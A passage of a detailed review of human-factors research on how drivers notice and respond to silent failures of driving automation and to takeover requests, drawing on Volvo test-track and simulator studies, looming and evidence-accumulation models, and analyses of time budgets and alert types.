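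How firmly a driver holds the wheel may matter too. The Volvo drivers only had to touch it. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect drivers may need to apply some minimum steering force to stay involved over a long drive, but they did not test this.

### Would the same drivers have done better without automation?

None of the Volvo drivers encountered the object while driving manually. Some people would presumably hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead of them in an ordinary car, so the 28 per cent crash rate cannot all be attributed to automation. Recent simulator studies that compare automated with manual driving help show how much automation contributes to such crashes.

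In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, twice manually and twice with partial automation and their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them the automation could not detect any hazards. Each drive included six events involving a pedestrian or an oncoming car. In three, the hazard became real, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road, and in the other three the pedestrian or car stopped short.

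Drivers generally spotted the hazards equally early in both modes. In the one case with a clear difference, a pedestrian who approached from the left and stopped at the kerb, they looked sooner with the automation on. But they acted later with the automation on in all three events where the hazard became real.

| Hazard | First action, manual driving | First action, partial automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
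| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard became real | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

The pedestrian from the left stepped out when the car was two seconds away. Manual drivers had typically begun to slow down or steer by then, while drivers supervising the automation typically acted with about 1.6 seconds left. Manual drivers were also more likely to respond to pedestrians who turned out not to cross. They seem to have acted when they thought a pedestrian might cross, while drivers supervising the automation more often waited until the pedestrian stepped out.

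The true delay may be somewhat smaller, because Lee and colleagues counted any turn of the steering wheel beyond two degrees as an action. People driving manually make small steering corrections all the time, so some of their early responses could be ordinary lane keeping. This does not affect the finding that drivers looked at the hazards about equally early.

Drivers may not realise that they are reacting more slowly. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study led by George Nasser at Macquarie University in Sydney. People drove about six kilometres with or without automation. Those with automation rated their own awareness of the situation higher, but their car travelled further before they reacted to a hazard. This happened both with hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and with surprises,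 such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

A delay of up to a second would be enough to turn some near misses on the Volvo track into crashes. It would not explain why some drivers did nothing. Lee's participants knew that the car would never brake for a hazard, so they had less reason to wait than the drivers on the Volvo track.

### When silent failures keep happening

Researchers can repeat a failure in a simulator, and drivers who face one every few minutes respond very differently from those on the Volvo track. For *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), 51 people, mostly students, took part in one of two experiments in a simulated town. They had to intervene about once every three minutes, and the researchers had told them that the automation could fail or switch itself off.

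Drivers responded quickly to obvious events. When the car was steering and controlling its own speed, they braked about 0.9 seconds after a stop sign appeared on the screen and about 1.0 second after the car in front braked hard. Nobody driving in this mode hit a pedestrian who walked into the road. The one collision happened in another mode, on a stretch where the driver was both steering and controlling the speed. De Winter and colleagues contrast the stop-sign response with an earlier study by Young and Stanton, in which drivers took 3.5 seconds to react to an automation failure they did not expect.

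However, some drivers failed to brake when the failure was hard to see. As the car approached certain red lights, the automation slowed it to 11 km/h and then switched off without warning, 12 to 20 metres before the junction. Unless the driver braked, the car would roll through the red light. This happened at least once to 8 of the 24 drivers when the car drove itself throughout, and to 10 when it drove itself only near junctions.

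These drivers had roughly four to six and a half seconds to respond, more than the Volvo drivers had after the object came fully into view. But the car was already slowing as it should, and the only signs of trouble were that it did not slow any further and its sound changed. An experienced driver might have noticed sooner. The low speed may also have made the failure seem unimportant.

How noticeable a failure is clearly matters, but other factors must matter too. A balloon car partly blocking the lane is probably about as noticeable as a braking car, but 8 of 30 drivers hit it. De Winter's drivers were alert because something went wrong every few minutes, while the Volvo drivers had watched the car drive itself reliably for half an hour. De Winter and colleagues did not report first and later failures separately, so their results cannot show whether drivers improved after the first one.

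Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, did separate them. Thirty people supervised a simulated car on a motorway at 70 mph. Six times in each of two drives, the automation switched off and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, a change the researchers deliberately made hard to notice. A symbol on the dashboard changed, but there was no sound. In one drive, the participants also had a non-driving task, finding and touching upward-pointing arrows on a screen.

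Drivers took back control after all 360 failures, in these average times:

| Order of failure | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| First | 2.21 s |
| Second | 1.71 s |
| Third | 1.57 s |

Drivers responded half a second more slowly to the first failure than to the second, a statistically significant difference. The pattern is similar for takeovers with an alert, where the biggest improvement also comes early.

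The table probably understates how slow a true first response is. Louw and colleagues counted failures separately for curves and straight roads, and for each drive, so every participant had four "first" failures, only one of which was really their first. At the extreme, if that one response accounted for the whole half-second difference, it could have been about two seconds slower than the average second response. The participants also knew in advance that the automation would fail without warning, which must have taken away much of the surprise.

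Drivers took back control every time, but in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, the centre of the car left its lane. Thirty-five of these departures happened in the drive with the arrows task. The task also slowed the average response from about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds. (The paper's results section appears to swap the two averages, but its conclusions are clear that the task slowed drivers.) Drivers responded faster on curves than on straight roads (1.5 seconds versus 2.4), probably because a car that stops steering on a curve visibly heads the wrong way. Yet 32 of the 50 lane departures were on curves, where drivers had less time to correct the car's path.

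Many drivers also checked the dashboard before or while they took over. When drivers were not doing the arrows task, the share of their fixations on the dashboard display and steering wheel rose from 19 per cent before the failure to 33 per cent in the two seconds after it, while the share on the road fell from 75 to 64 per cent. They were probably checking whether the automation was still on. The check is sensible, but at 70 mph the car travels more than 60 metres in those two seconds.

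Lee and colleagues also looked for improvement over the 24 events each participant met, and found very little. Drivers became quicker to look at the turning car and less likely to react to the pedestrian who stopped at the left-hand kerb, but they did not act significantly sooner on any of the real hazards. A test for a trend across many events could miss a slow response that occurred only in the first one. The drivers may also have had little left to learn, because they knew before they set off that the car would never respond to a hazard.

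## Why do drivers who see the hazard respond late or not at all?

Drivers who watch a hazard approach without acting are probably waiting for the car to deal with it. On the Swedish test track, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Pipkorn and colleagues cite this figure from an earlier analysis of the same drivers, in which 77 per cent of those who crashed said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Some may have been making excuses, but their answers fit what they did. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement is mainly a matter of understanding the need to act, rather than of looking at the threat or holding the wheel.

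### Waiting for the car to brake

Predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience, offers a more formal version of this idea. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will pick up next and responds mainly to errors in those predictions. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018) applied the theory to driving in *Great expectations*. They argue that drivers in an emergency respond to unexpected looming rather than to looming as such.

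One example, based on a real near-crash, involves no automation. A driver comes up behind a lorry that is turning off the road. The lorry looms quickly in her view, but she keeps her speed because lorries in this position have always been out of the way by the time she arrived. This time another vehicle blocks the lorry, and it stops halfway through the turn. The looming becomes unexpected only at that point, so she has to brake or swerve late, even though she saw the lorry all along and her reflexes were normal.

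A driver who has used reliable automation for a while also learns to predict what the car will do. On the test track, the account would run as follows:

1. For 30 minutes the car handles everything, and the driver comes to expect that it will continue to.
2. The vehicle in front moves aside and uncovers the object. The driver sees it and expects the car to brake or steer around it.
3. The image of the object grows. It would also grow at first if the car were about to brake, so the driver has no reason yet to change her mind.
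4. The car keeps its speed, and the image grows faster than it would if the car were braking.
5. The driver realises that the car is not going to act, and steers.

How long the driver waits at the third step depends on how hard she expects the car to brake. From 70 km/h, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes about 63 metres to stop the car. A driver who expects that should be alarmed as soon as she sees the object 60 metres ahead, because the car should already be slowing. An emergency stop takes only about 24 metres, so a driver who expects one can't be sure the car has failed until 1.2 seconds before impact. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object. The match may be a coincidence, since we don't know how hard they expected the car to brake, but it shows how waiting for the car can use up nearly all the available time.

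### How fast the image grows

An object of width W at distance d fills an angle of roughly W ÷ d radians in the driver's view. If the car closes in on it at speed v, the angle grows at about

rate of growth = W × v ÷ d²

At a constant closing speed, an object's image grows four times as fast when the object is half as far away, because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The growth is therefore easy to miss at first and then becomes rapid.

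The Volvo was travelling at 19.4 metres per second. Suppose the balloon car was 1.8 metres wide and the garbage bag 0.6 metres. At 60 metres, the balloon car's image grew at 1.8 × 19.4 ÷ 60² ≈ 0.0097 radians per second, or a little over half a degree per second. The bag's image reached that rate at about 35 metres, about 1.3 seconds later.

| Distance | Time left | Growth, balloon car | Growth, bag |
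|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.1 s | 0.010 rad/s | 0.003 rad/s |
| 40 m | 2.1 s | 0.022 rad/s | 0.007 rad/s |
| 20 m | 1.0 s | 0.087 rad/s | 0.029 rad/s |

When the object first came into view, 206 metres away, its image was growing about 12 times more slowly than at 60 metres. Drivers who looked surprised at that stage were probably reacting to recognising something in the road rather than to the growth of its image (looming).

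If drivers steered once the obstacle's image was growing at a certain rate, they should have steered later for the bag than for the balloon car. A driver who steered 1.5 seconds before reaching the balloon car would have steered about 0.9 seconds before reaching the bag. Drivers did not steer significantly later for the bag, but an experiment with 30 drivers in each group could have missed a difference of this size.

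Another possibility is that drivers use the angle divided by its rate of growth:

(W ÷ d) ÷ (W × v ÷ d²) = d ÷ v

The width cancels out, leaving the time to collision. By this measure, a bag and a car at the same distance are equally urgent. Engström and colleagues cite research on real rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which drivers typically did not respond until the inverse of the time to collision reached a certain level.

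### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Many models of braking and steering assume that drivers who detect a problem respond only once the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. The stronger the evidence, the sooner they respond.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind for manual driving. The simulated driver cannot detect looming below a minimum rate, and assumes that other road users will follow the rules until they visibly break them. At each moment the model calculates how badly the current plan fits what is happening and adds this "surprise" to a running total. When the total is high enough, the simulated driver makes a new plan. The researchers tuned the model to human data on two situations, a braking vehicle ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the lane, and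 it reproduced human behaviour closely in both. To test whether it generalises, they ran it with the same settings on a third situation, a car that fails to give way at a junction.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes timing a driver's response from when the evidence becomes surprising, rather than from when the hazard appears. By that measure, a driver on the test track who trusted the automation may have been surprised late but then responded at normal speed.

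A small calculation shows how automation could delay a response within such a model. Adding up the growth of an image over time gives the total increase in its angle. Suppose a driver steers once this total reaches 0.03 radians, a figure chosen only for illustration, and compare three drivers:

| Driver | Steers for the balloon car at | Steers for the bag at |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all growth from 60 m onwards | 30 m (1.5 s left) | 15 m (0.8 s left) |
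| Counts growth at half the normal rate | 20 m (1.0 s left) | 9 m (0.4 s left) |
| Expects the car to brake, so ignores all growth until 30 m | 20 m (1.0 s left) | 12 m (0.6 s left) |

The driver who accumulates evidence slowly steers in response to the balloon car at the same moment as the driver who expects their own car to brake, so steering times for that object alone can't distinguish them. For the bag, their steering times differ by 0.2 seconds, which ordinary variation between drivers could easily hide.

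*How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. In the study, the system failed without warning to slow the car when that vehicle braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. The delay was longer when the failure was less urgent.

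In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) then adapted models of manual braking in two ways. One version accumulated evidence more slowly, and the other subtracted the looming that a driver would expect if the system were working. They report that both versions reproduced the pattern in the data. The study is therefore good evidence that automation changes how drivers respond to looming, but not that expectation is the reason.

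*Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, a Virginia Tech project on automated vehicles that travel in close convoy, also supports looming-based models. It found that they captured drivers' responses better than traditional models did.

### When the steering fails silently

Accumulation can also explain how people respond when the car drifts. Mole and colleagues had 20 people supervise a simulated car at about 18 mph on a bending road. In each 15-second trial, the automated steering developed a constant error. The researchers used 28 versions of the error, which would take the car out of its lane in anywhere from 2.2 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

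If drivers always needed the same time to react, each extra second of time budget would leave them with an extra second to spare. If they always waited until the car was a certain time from the edge, they would have nothing extra to spare. The actual result was in between:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time budget (in seconds)

With a time budget of 2.2 seconds, drivers took over after about 1.1 seconds, and with 9.6 seconds, they took over after about 5.8. Each extra second of budget therefore delayed the takeover by about 0.64 seconds and left drivers about 0.36 seconds more to spare. Mole and colleagues point out that accumulation could explain this, because a small error over a long time can add up to as much as a large error over a short time. However, they did not test this by fitting an accumulation model to the data and comparing it with other models.

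Drivers left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25 per cent. But they had each completed up to 192 trials and knew that the steering would go wrong, so they were in a very different position from a driver facing a first failure. To estimate how surprise might change the result, Mole and colleagues added a one-second delay to their statistical model, based on the pooled difference between first and second takeovers. The model then predicted that a car that stopped steering on a typical bend on a British motorway or rural road would leave its lane more than three-quarters of the time. This is a simulation based on low-speed driving, but it shows how little room for delay there is on a bend.

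### Other explanations

Looking away can delay a response, but some drivers crash after staring at the hazard for several seconds. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) had 75 people supervise a partially automated car in a motorway simulator. Twice during the 20-minute drive, the vehicle ahead braked hard. Three seconds before each incident, a flashing symbol warned drivers that the automation was "uncertain". Nineteen drivers crashed the first time and four the second time.

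Drivers who crashed at the first event directed only about half of their fixations at the centre of the road in the two seconds after the symbol appeared. Drivers who did not crash directed 71 per cent there in the first second and 84 per cent in the next. In the third second, the drivers who crashed directed 97 per cent of their fixations there. They kept watching closely as the vehicle ahead began to brake, but still acted too late.

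A clear view of the road before the alert did not protect drivers either. The researchers had hidden the road from some drivers with simulated fog or given them other tasks before the alert. Five of the 15 drivers with a clear view and no task crashed, compared with two of the 15 who could not see the road and were answering quiz questions. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but they do not suggest that a blocked view before the alert was the main cause of the crashes.

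Drowsiness is another possible explanation, since half an hour with nothing to do is tiring, but few drivers can have been nodding off. Pipkorn and colleagues counted any eye closure longer than 150 milliseconds as looking away, and drivers' eyes were still on the road more than 90 per cent of the time for most of the approach. Someone can be drowsy with open eyes, but general slowness should delay noticing as well as acting. High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. They differed clearly only later, when they had to put their hands on the wheel and steer.

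The time it takes to reach for the wheel cannot be the main cause of late responses, because drivers who were required to hold the wheel steered no sooner than those who were not. Of the 30 drivers required to hold it, 28 already had their hands on it more than 13 seconds before reaching the object.

Slower accumulation of evidence is harder to rule out. It can explain why some drivers steered late and others never steered, since those who never did may have run out of time before reaching the threshold. But it does not explain why evidence would build up more slowly, or why nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the slower build-up could come from a lasting difference between individuals or from using automation, and that the model cannot distinguish these. Mental distraction seems too weak to cause it, at least in alert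 drivers. When Mole's participants had to listen for particular letters while supervising the car, they took over with only about 0.1 seconds less to spare.

### Drivers who trusted the car and still avoided the object

Trust alone cannot explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those 25 put their hands on the wheel and began to steer at about the same times as the low-trust drivers. If trust were a stable attitude that slows people down, they should have been late too.

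Other results also suggest that drivers' general level of trust is a poor guide to how they will respond. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), a study of cruise control failures, found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced their reaction, but their trust in it did not. In Mole's experiment, about 61 per cent of the variability in the model's predictions came from the same driver responding differently on different occasions, and only about 35 per cent from differences between drivers. Some of the high-trust drivers on the track may have responded sooner on that occasion than they would have on another.

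The expectation account does not easily explain these 25 drivers either, because most high-trust drivers said they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers can supervise at different levels of detail. Some predict from moment to moment how the view ahead should change. Others track only the general situation, for instance that the car is following another vehicle and all is well. Drivers who track only the general situation have no detailed prediction for the looming to contradict, so they have to form one before they notice that anything is wrong.

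Some evidence supports this. Most of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road too little during the drive. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to look surprised later than those who did not, but this difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance (p = 0.028, against a threshold of 0.01). The researchers had no separate measure of how closely each driver was predicting the view ahead, so explaining the 25 drivers this way requires another assumption.

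The simulator study of town driving by Lee and colleagues poses a different problem for the expectation account. Their drivers acted later with the automation on, even though they knew that it would never brake for a hazard. A habit of letting the car drive may persist despite what a driver has been told, but counting habits that contradict people's beliefs as "expectation" makes it much harder to find a result that would count against the account.

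The theory also doesn't clearly predict how confident drivers will respond. According to Engström and colleagues, an error carries more weight when it contradicts a confident prediction, so a trusting driver should respond faster once the car has clearly failed. But they also expect confident drivers to monitor the road less, which should make them slower. Without knowing which effect is stronger, we could fit the theory to either result.

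### How to test the expectation account

Pipkorn and colleagues applied the expectation account to the test-track results after the experiments were done. The general theory already existed, but the experiments compared hand positions and types of object, not expectations. Drivers reported what they had expected only after the event. The account is the best available explanation of why so many drivers watched the object and did not act in time, but these data cannot confirm it.

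Pipkorn and colleagues propose varying how strongly drivers expect a conflict and how well they know the system's limits. They also suggest adding a warning to the same scenario. That would be a weak test of any one explanation, because a warning would be expected to help under almost all of them.

A stronger test would control what drivers learn to expect. Two groups could supervise equally reliable cars, with one group's car always starting to brake five seconds before reaching slower traffic and the other's two and a half seconds before. After the same number of faultless stops, both cars would fail to brake for an identical object that had been in view for eight seconds. If drivers wait for the car to act, those used to late braking should respond later. If automation only makes drivers accumulate evidence more slowly, both groups should respond at about the same time.

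Late braking might also make drivers nervous and so quicker to act, which could hide the effect, so the researchers would need to measure trust before the failure. They could also include a third group whose car never brakes for stationary objects, so that these drivers learn from experience to brake themselves. If this group responded just as late as the others, expectation could not be the main reason for the delay.

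## Does a takeover request make the first takeover safe?

Drivers who get a takeover request early enough usually avoid the hazard, although most of the evidence comes from alert people who had practised switching the automation off. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (*It's about time!*, 2022) returned to the Swedish test track and repeated the balloon-car scenario with a request added. None of the 33 drivers who got a request hit the balloon car, whereas 8 of 30 had hit it without one in the earlier experiment. But another 15 drivers in the new experiment got no alert and also avoided it.

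### The balloon car again, with a request

As before, the vehicle ahead moved aside after 30 minutes and revealed the balloon car about three seconds away. This time the car simulated conditional automation, and the researchers told the 33 drivers to be ready to resume driving at any time. When the request sounded, the drivers had to switch the automation off with the same two buttons as in the Gothenburg road study. They had practised this beforehand.

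Seventeen drivers got the request 9 seconds before they would reach the balloon car, which gave them about 6 seconds to get ready before the vehicle ahead moved aside. Another 16 got it 18 seconds before, which gave them about 15 seconds. The 15 drivers who got no alert used adaptive cruise control and steered the car themselves.

| Average time | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the instrument display | 0.8 s after request | 0.8 s after request |
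| Hand on the wheel | 2.7 s after | 2.7 s after |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s after | 2.9 s after |
| Automation off | 4.4 s after | 5.0 s after |
| Eyes on the road for good | 5.7 s after | 9.3 s after |
| Start of steering | 2.5 s before the object | 3.2 s before the object |

Drivers got ready at about the same pace in both groups. Those with the early request took perhaps half a second longer to switch the automation off, though the data are also compatible with no difference. These drivers could then use the remaining time to look around. The balloon car was visible from the crest in the road until about eight seconds before the driver's car would reach it. Twelve of the 16 drivers with the early request said they had noticed it before the vehicle ahead moved aside, compared with 6 of the 17 with the late request.

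Many drivers with the early request also braked as a precaution. (The paper's results section appears to swap the two groups' braking counts, but according to both its abstract and discussion, the early request led to earlier braking.) Part of this advantage is specific to the track, because an early request helps less when there is nothing to see until the last moment.

### Why the request can't take all the credit

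The driver's role, the instructions and the time available all differed from the unprompted experiment.

| | Partial automation | Adaptive cruise control | Conditional automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | None | None | Takeover request |
| Driver's job for 30 minutes | Watch the road | Steer and watch the road | Be ready for a request |
| Who was steering when the balloon car appeared | The car | The driver | The driver |
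| Drivers who hit it | 8 of 30 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 33 |

All 48 drivers who were already steering avoided the balloon car, whether or not they had received a request. Every driver who got a request had switched the automation off and was driving manually by the time the balloon car appeared, so they had no reason to wait for their own car to steer around it. Pipkorn and colleagues think the request made the driver's responsibility clear, and 32 of the 33 drivers said afterwards that they had known they needed to act. So did all 15 drivers with cruise control. The request may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to drive before the balloon car appeared. To isolate the effect of the alert, researchers would have to sound it for some supervising drivers and not others, and leave the automation on for both groups.

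The gap between 8 of 30 and none of 33 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002, Fisher's exact test), but the researchers did not randomly assign drivers to the two experiments. The groups were also too small to show that the late request is safe. Even with no crashes among 17 drivers, the true crash rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

Each driver met the balloon car only once, so the experiment can't show whether a first takeover with a request is worse than a later one. Practice may also have made this takeover easier. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis that brings together the Swedish track and road experiments, Pipkorn (2022) notes that drivers in the San Francisco road study took much longer to take over. She thinks this is likely because they had no training or previous experience of takeover requests.

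### Why drivers with more time are slower but safer

Drivers generally respond more slowly but drive better when they have more time. Liang and colleagues list the results of a 2024 experiment in which Wu and colleagues tested four time budgets. The last column of the table is the difference between the first two.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
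| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

The drivers given three seconds' warning responded fastest, but they had less than a second left to avoid a collision. Those given 15 seconds responded a second later and had almost 12 seconds left.

Drivers with time to spare can put the phone down, sit up and check the mirrors before they take over, but they may also just wait. In most simulator experiments, the request comes just as the hazard appears, and the driver switches the automation off by braking or steering. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers given plenty of time in these experiments wait until the hazard requires action, so the researchers are partly measuring how long drivers take to respond to the hazard rather than to the request.

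Their own results support this. An earlier review by McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of time budget adds 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. By that estimate, drivers who get the request nine seconds earlier would take 2.43 seconds longer to take over, but on the track the difference was only about 0.58 seconds. Those drivers had to press buttons first and could not yet see a hazard, so they had less reason to wait.

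Drivers also have less time to deal with a hazard if the request comes together with it rather than before it. If both come seven seconds before a collision, a driver who needs 4.4 seconds to put a phone away and switch the automation off has 2.6 seconds left to deal with the hazard, while someone driving manually has all seven. Pipkorn argues that some of the poor driving after takeovers in simulators may be due to this lost time, and not to any lasting effect of automation on the driver's awareness.

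Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget in two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed, researchers recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, this left a buffer of 6.0 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A driver who gets a very early request may look up, see nothing wrong, and ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve with longer budgets up to a point and then slowly get worse. They have not fitted this curve to data, so designers can't yet use it to find the best budget.

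### Sound, vibration and visual alerts

A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a purely visual alert. In the pooled analysis of 129 studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual alert alone. Each comparison comes from five or fewer studies, and other experiments have found smaller gaps. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues reproduce, drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual alert, 2.49 to vibration and 2.32 to sound. They took between 2.11 and 2.22 seconds to respond to combinations of these alerts, and were no faster with all three than with two.

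There is less agreement on the details of vibration alerts. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies, reports that the evidence on where drivers should feel the vibration is fragmented.

An alert that drivers recognise sooner does not necessarily produce a quicker takeover. Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, used a simulator to compare a basic interface with one that combined visual, sound and vibration cues and adapted its feedback. With the second interface, drivers recognised the request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover, and they came close to a collision less often. The interfaces differed in several ways, so the combination of alerts may not explain these results.

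The dissertation also includes a meta-analysis of 51 studies of partial and conditional automation. Its main result is an equation for the average takeover time in seconds, which in part reads

takeover time = 3.08 − 4.08 (if there is an alert) + 2.32 (if the takeover is urgent) + 0.11 × time budget + other terms

The other terms include traffic, the driver's age and the type of display. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, reduces the predicted time by 0.93 seconds.

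The 4.08-second figure for the alert is hard to take literally because it is longer than an entire typical takeover. Experiments that compared takeovers with and without a request found an average difference of 0.58 seconds. The larger figure probably reflects other differences between the studies that used alerts and those that did not.

Sekadakis finds that urgency makes takeovers slower, but in the earlier analysis of 129 studies, drivers took over in 2.25 seconds on average in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. The earlier analysis defined urgency largely by the time budget, so its urgent takeovers were mostly those with eight seconds or less. Sekadakis includes the time budget as a separate term, so his estimate compares urgent and non-urgent takeovers with the same budget. Drivers could be slower in urgent situations in that comparison because it is harder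 to work out what to do.

This explains only part of the disagreement. The equation still predicts that an urgent takeover with a 5-second budget will be slower than a non-urgent one with a 15-second budget, by 2.32 − 0.11 × 10 ≈ 1.2 seconds. Short budgets and urgent situations usually go together, so a regression across studies can't easily separate their effects. Experiments that vary only the budget are better evidence, and in these, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the larger budget.

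### What still goes wrong after a request

Drivers may swerve or brake too hard when the request comes late. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, drivers had five or seven seconds after a request to avoid an obstacle. Their peak accelerations, which reflect how sharply they steered and braked, were two to three times those of manual drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues found a much smaller effect on the track. The highest sideways acceleration averaged 2.5 m/s² with the late request, 2.1 with cruise control and 1.5 with the early request. Drivers in the track experiment were in a real car, had more time to respond and got the request before the hazard appeared, and Pipkorn acknowledges that her studies can't fully separate these influences.

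Some drivers take control before they know what is happening on the road. On the Gothenburg ring road, drivers usually looked at the instrument display first after the request, and about 5 per cent switched the automation off without having looked ahead. On the track, 6 of the 33 drivers did not look up at the road between the request and switching the automation off, though some of them may already have been watching the road when the request came.

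Many drivers given the late request did not look steadily at the road until the vehicle ahead began to move aside, and some did so even later. This may be why drivers given the late request took 0.75 seconds on average to react to that movement, compared with 0.47 seconds for drivers with cruise control.

The slowest drivers need far longer than the average. Three of the 16 drivers who got the early request took ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. By then, UN rules would allow a car to begin stopping itself. Two of the three failed at their first attempt with the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late or even crashed with the late request. Across the track and road experiments, the longest time a driver took to switch the automation off was 11.6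 seconds.

We can estimate how common such delays are from a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate. Older drivers who had been reading took over after 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long upper tail, 5 per cent of such drivers would take more than 7.8 seconds and 1 per cent more than 10.3. The situation was not urgent, so some of them could presumably have been quicker.

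All 80 drivers in the Swedish experiments that used takeover requests responded, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 4 per cent. The participants were all Volvo employees and had a test leader in the car. A driver who has fallen asleep alone on a motorway may well not respond.

A vague, late alert may do little to improve a driver's first response. In the motorway simulator experiment by Louw, Madigan and colleagues, a quarter of the drivers crashed at the first event despite a flashing "uncertain" symbol.

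### The car has to know that it needs help

On the track, the researchers knew where the balloon car was and could time the request accordingly. At 70 km/h, a request 18 seconds ahead had to come 350 metres before the balloon car, while it was still out of sight. A production car would need another source for this information, and Pipkorn and colleagues suggest radio messages from other vehicles. Motorway speeds increase the distance needed, so at 120 km/h even ten seconds' notice requires the information 333 metres in advance.

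Pipkorn concludes that an automated car must detect at least ten seconds ahead, and probably longer, that the driver will be needed, and must keep driving safely in the meantime. That is realistic for the end of a mapped stretch of motorway, but impossible for an object that the sensors never detect or a fault that the car does not detect. Until cars can give drivers enough time, she recommends nothing more advanced than partial automation, under which drivers would still have to notice some failures without a request.

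## Does a longer flawless run make the first takeover worse?

In three experiments, drivers took over about as safely after 14 to 30 minutes of faultless automation as after five minutes, but in two others they took over less safely after 50 minutes or an hour. The car requested the takeover in all five, so the results apply more to conditional automation than to drivers who must notice a failure themselves. A simulator study that followed 49 people through a week of commuting is closer to ordinary use, though a week is still far shorter than months without a failure.

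### Minutes, experience and tiredness

A "long, reliable run" could mean that the automation has been on for many minutes, that the car has handled many situations correctly, or that the driver has become tired or bored. These usually increase together, but not always. A driver can become drowsy during an hour on an empty motorway without learning how the car handles difficult situations. In ten minutes of heavy traffic, she may see it stop correctly dozens of times without getting tired.

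Tiredness should make the driver slower to notice and to act during a takeover, and it should go away after a rest. Experience of correct stops should make the driver more confident that the car will handle the next one, and this confidence can carry over to the next day. Time spent in automated driving probably matters mostly because it brings tiredness and experience, although a driver may also forget how to switch the automation off.

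A formula from the mathematician Laplace shows how experience might build confidence. If someone starts with no idea how reliable the car is and then sees it handle n situations without an error, a reasonable estimate is

chance of failure next time = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

This gives about 8 per cent after 10 situations, 1 per cent after 100 and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. People don't calculate like this, but the formula shows why a driver may learn very little from an uneventful half hour. If nothing happens that the car could get wrong, n stays the same however long the drive is.

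### Experiments that varied the length of the run

The clearest harmful effect comes from the longest run. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019) had 30 people watch a film of their choice in a moving simulator. The car drove itself for ten minutes, then an hour, then another ten minutes, with a takeover request at the end of each run. After the hour, drivers were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply than after a shorter run.

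The hour-long run came between the two ten-minute runs. Drivers usually get faster with practice, which could explain why the takeover was worse after the hour than after the final ten minutes, but not why it was worse than after the first ten. Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short runs over one long one, but all 30 drivers had the same sequence, so the experiment did not compare an unbroken hour with an hour split into short runs.

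*Automation aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) compared shorter runs on a test track. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Each participant passed four times through traffic cones laid out like roadworks: twice in manual driving, once after 4.5 minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes. About half had the longer run first. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the cones, while the vehicle ahead still hid them.

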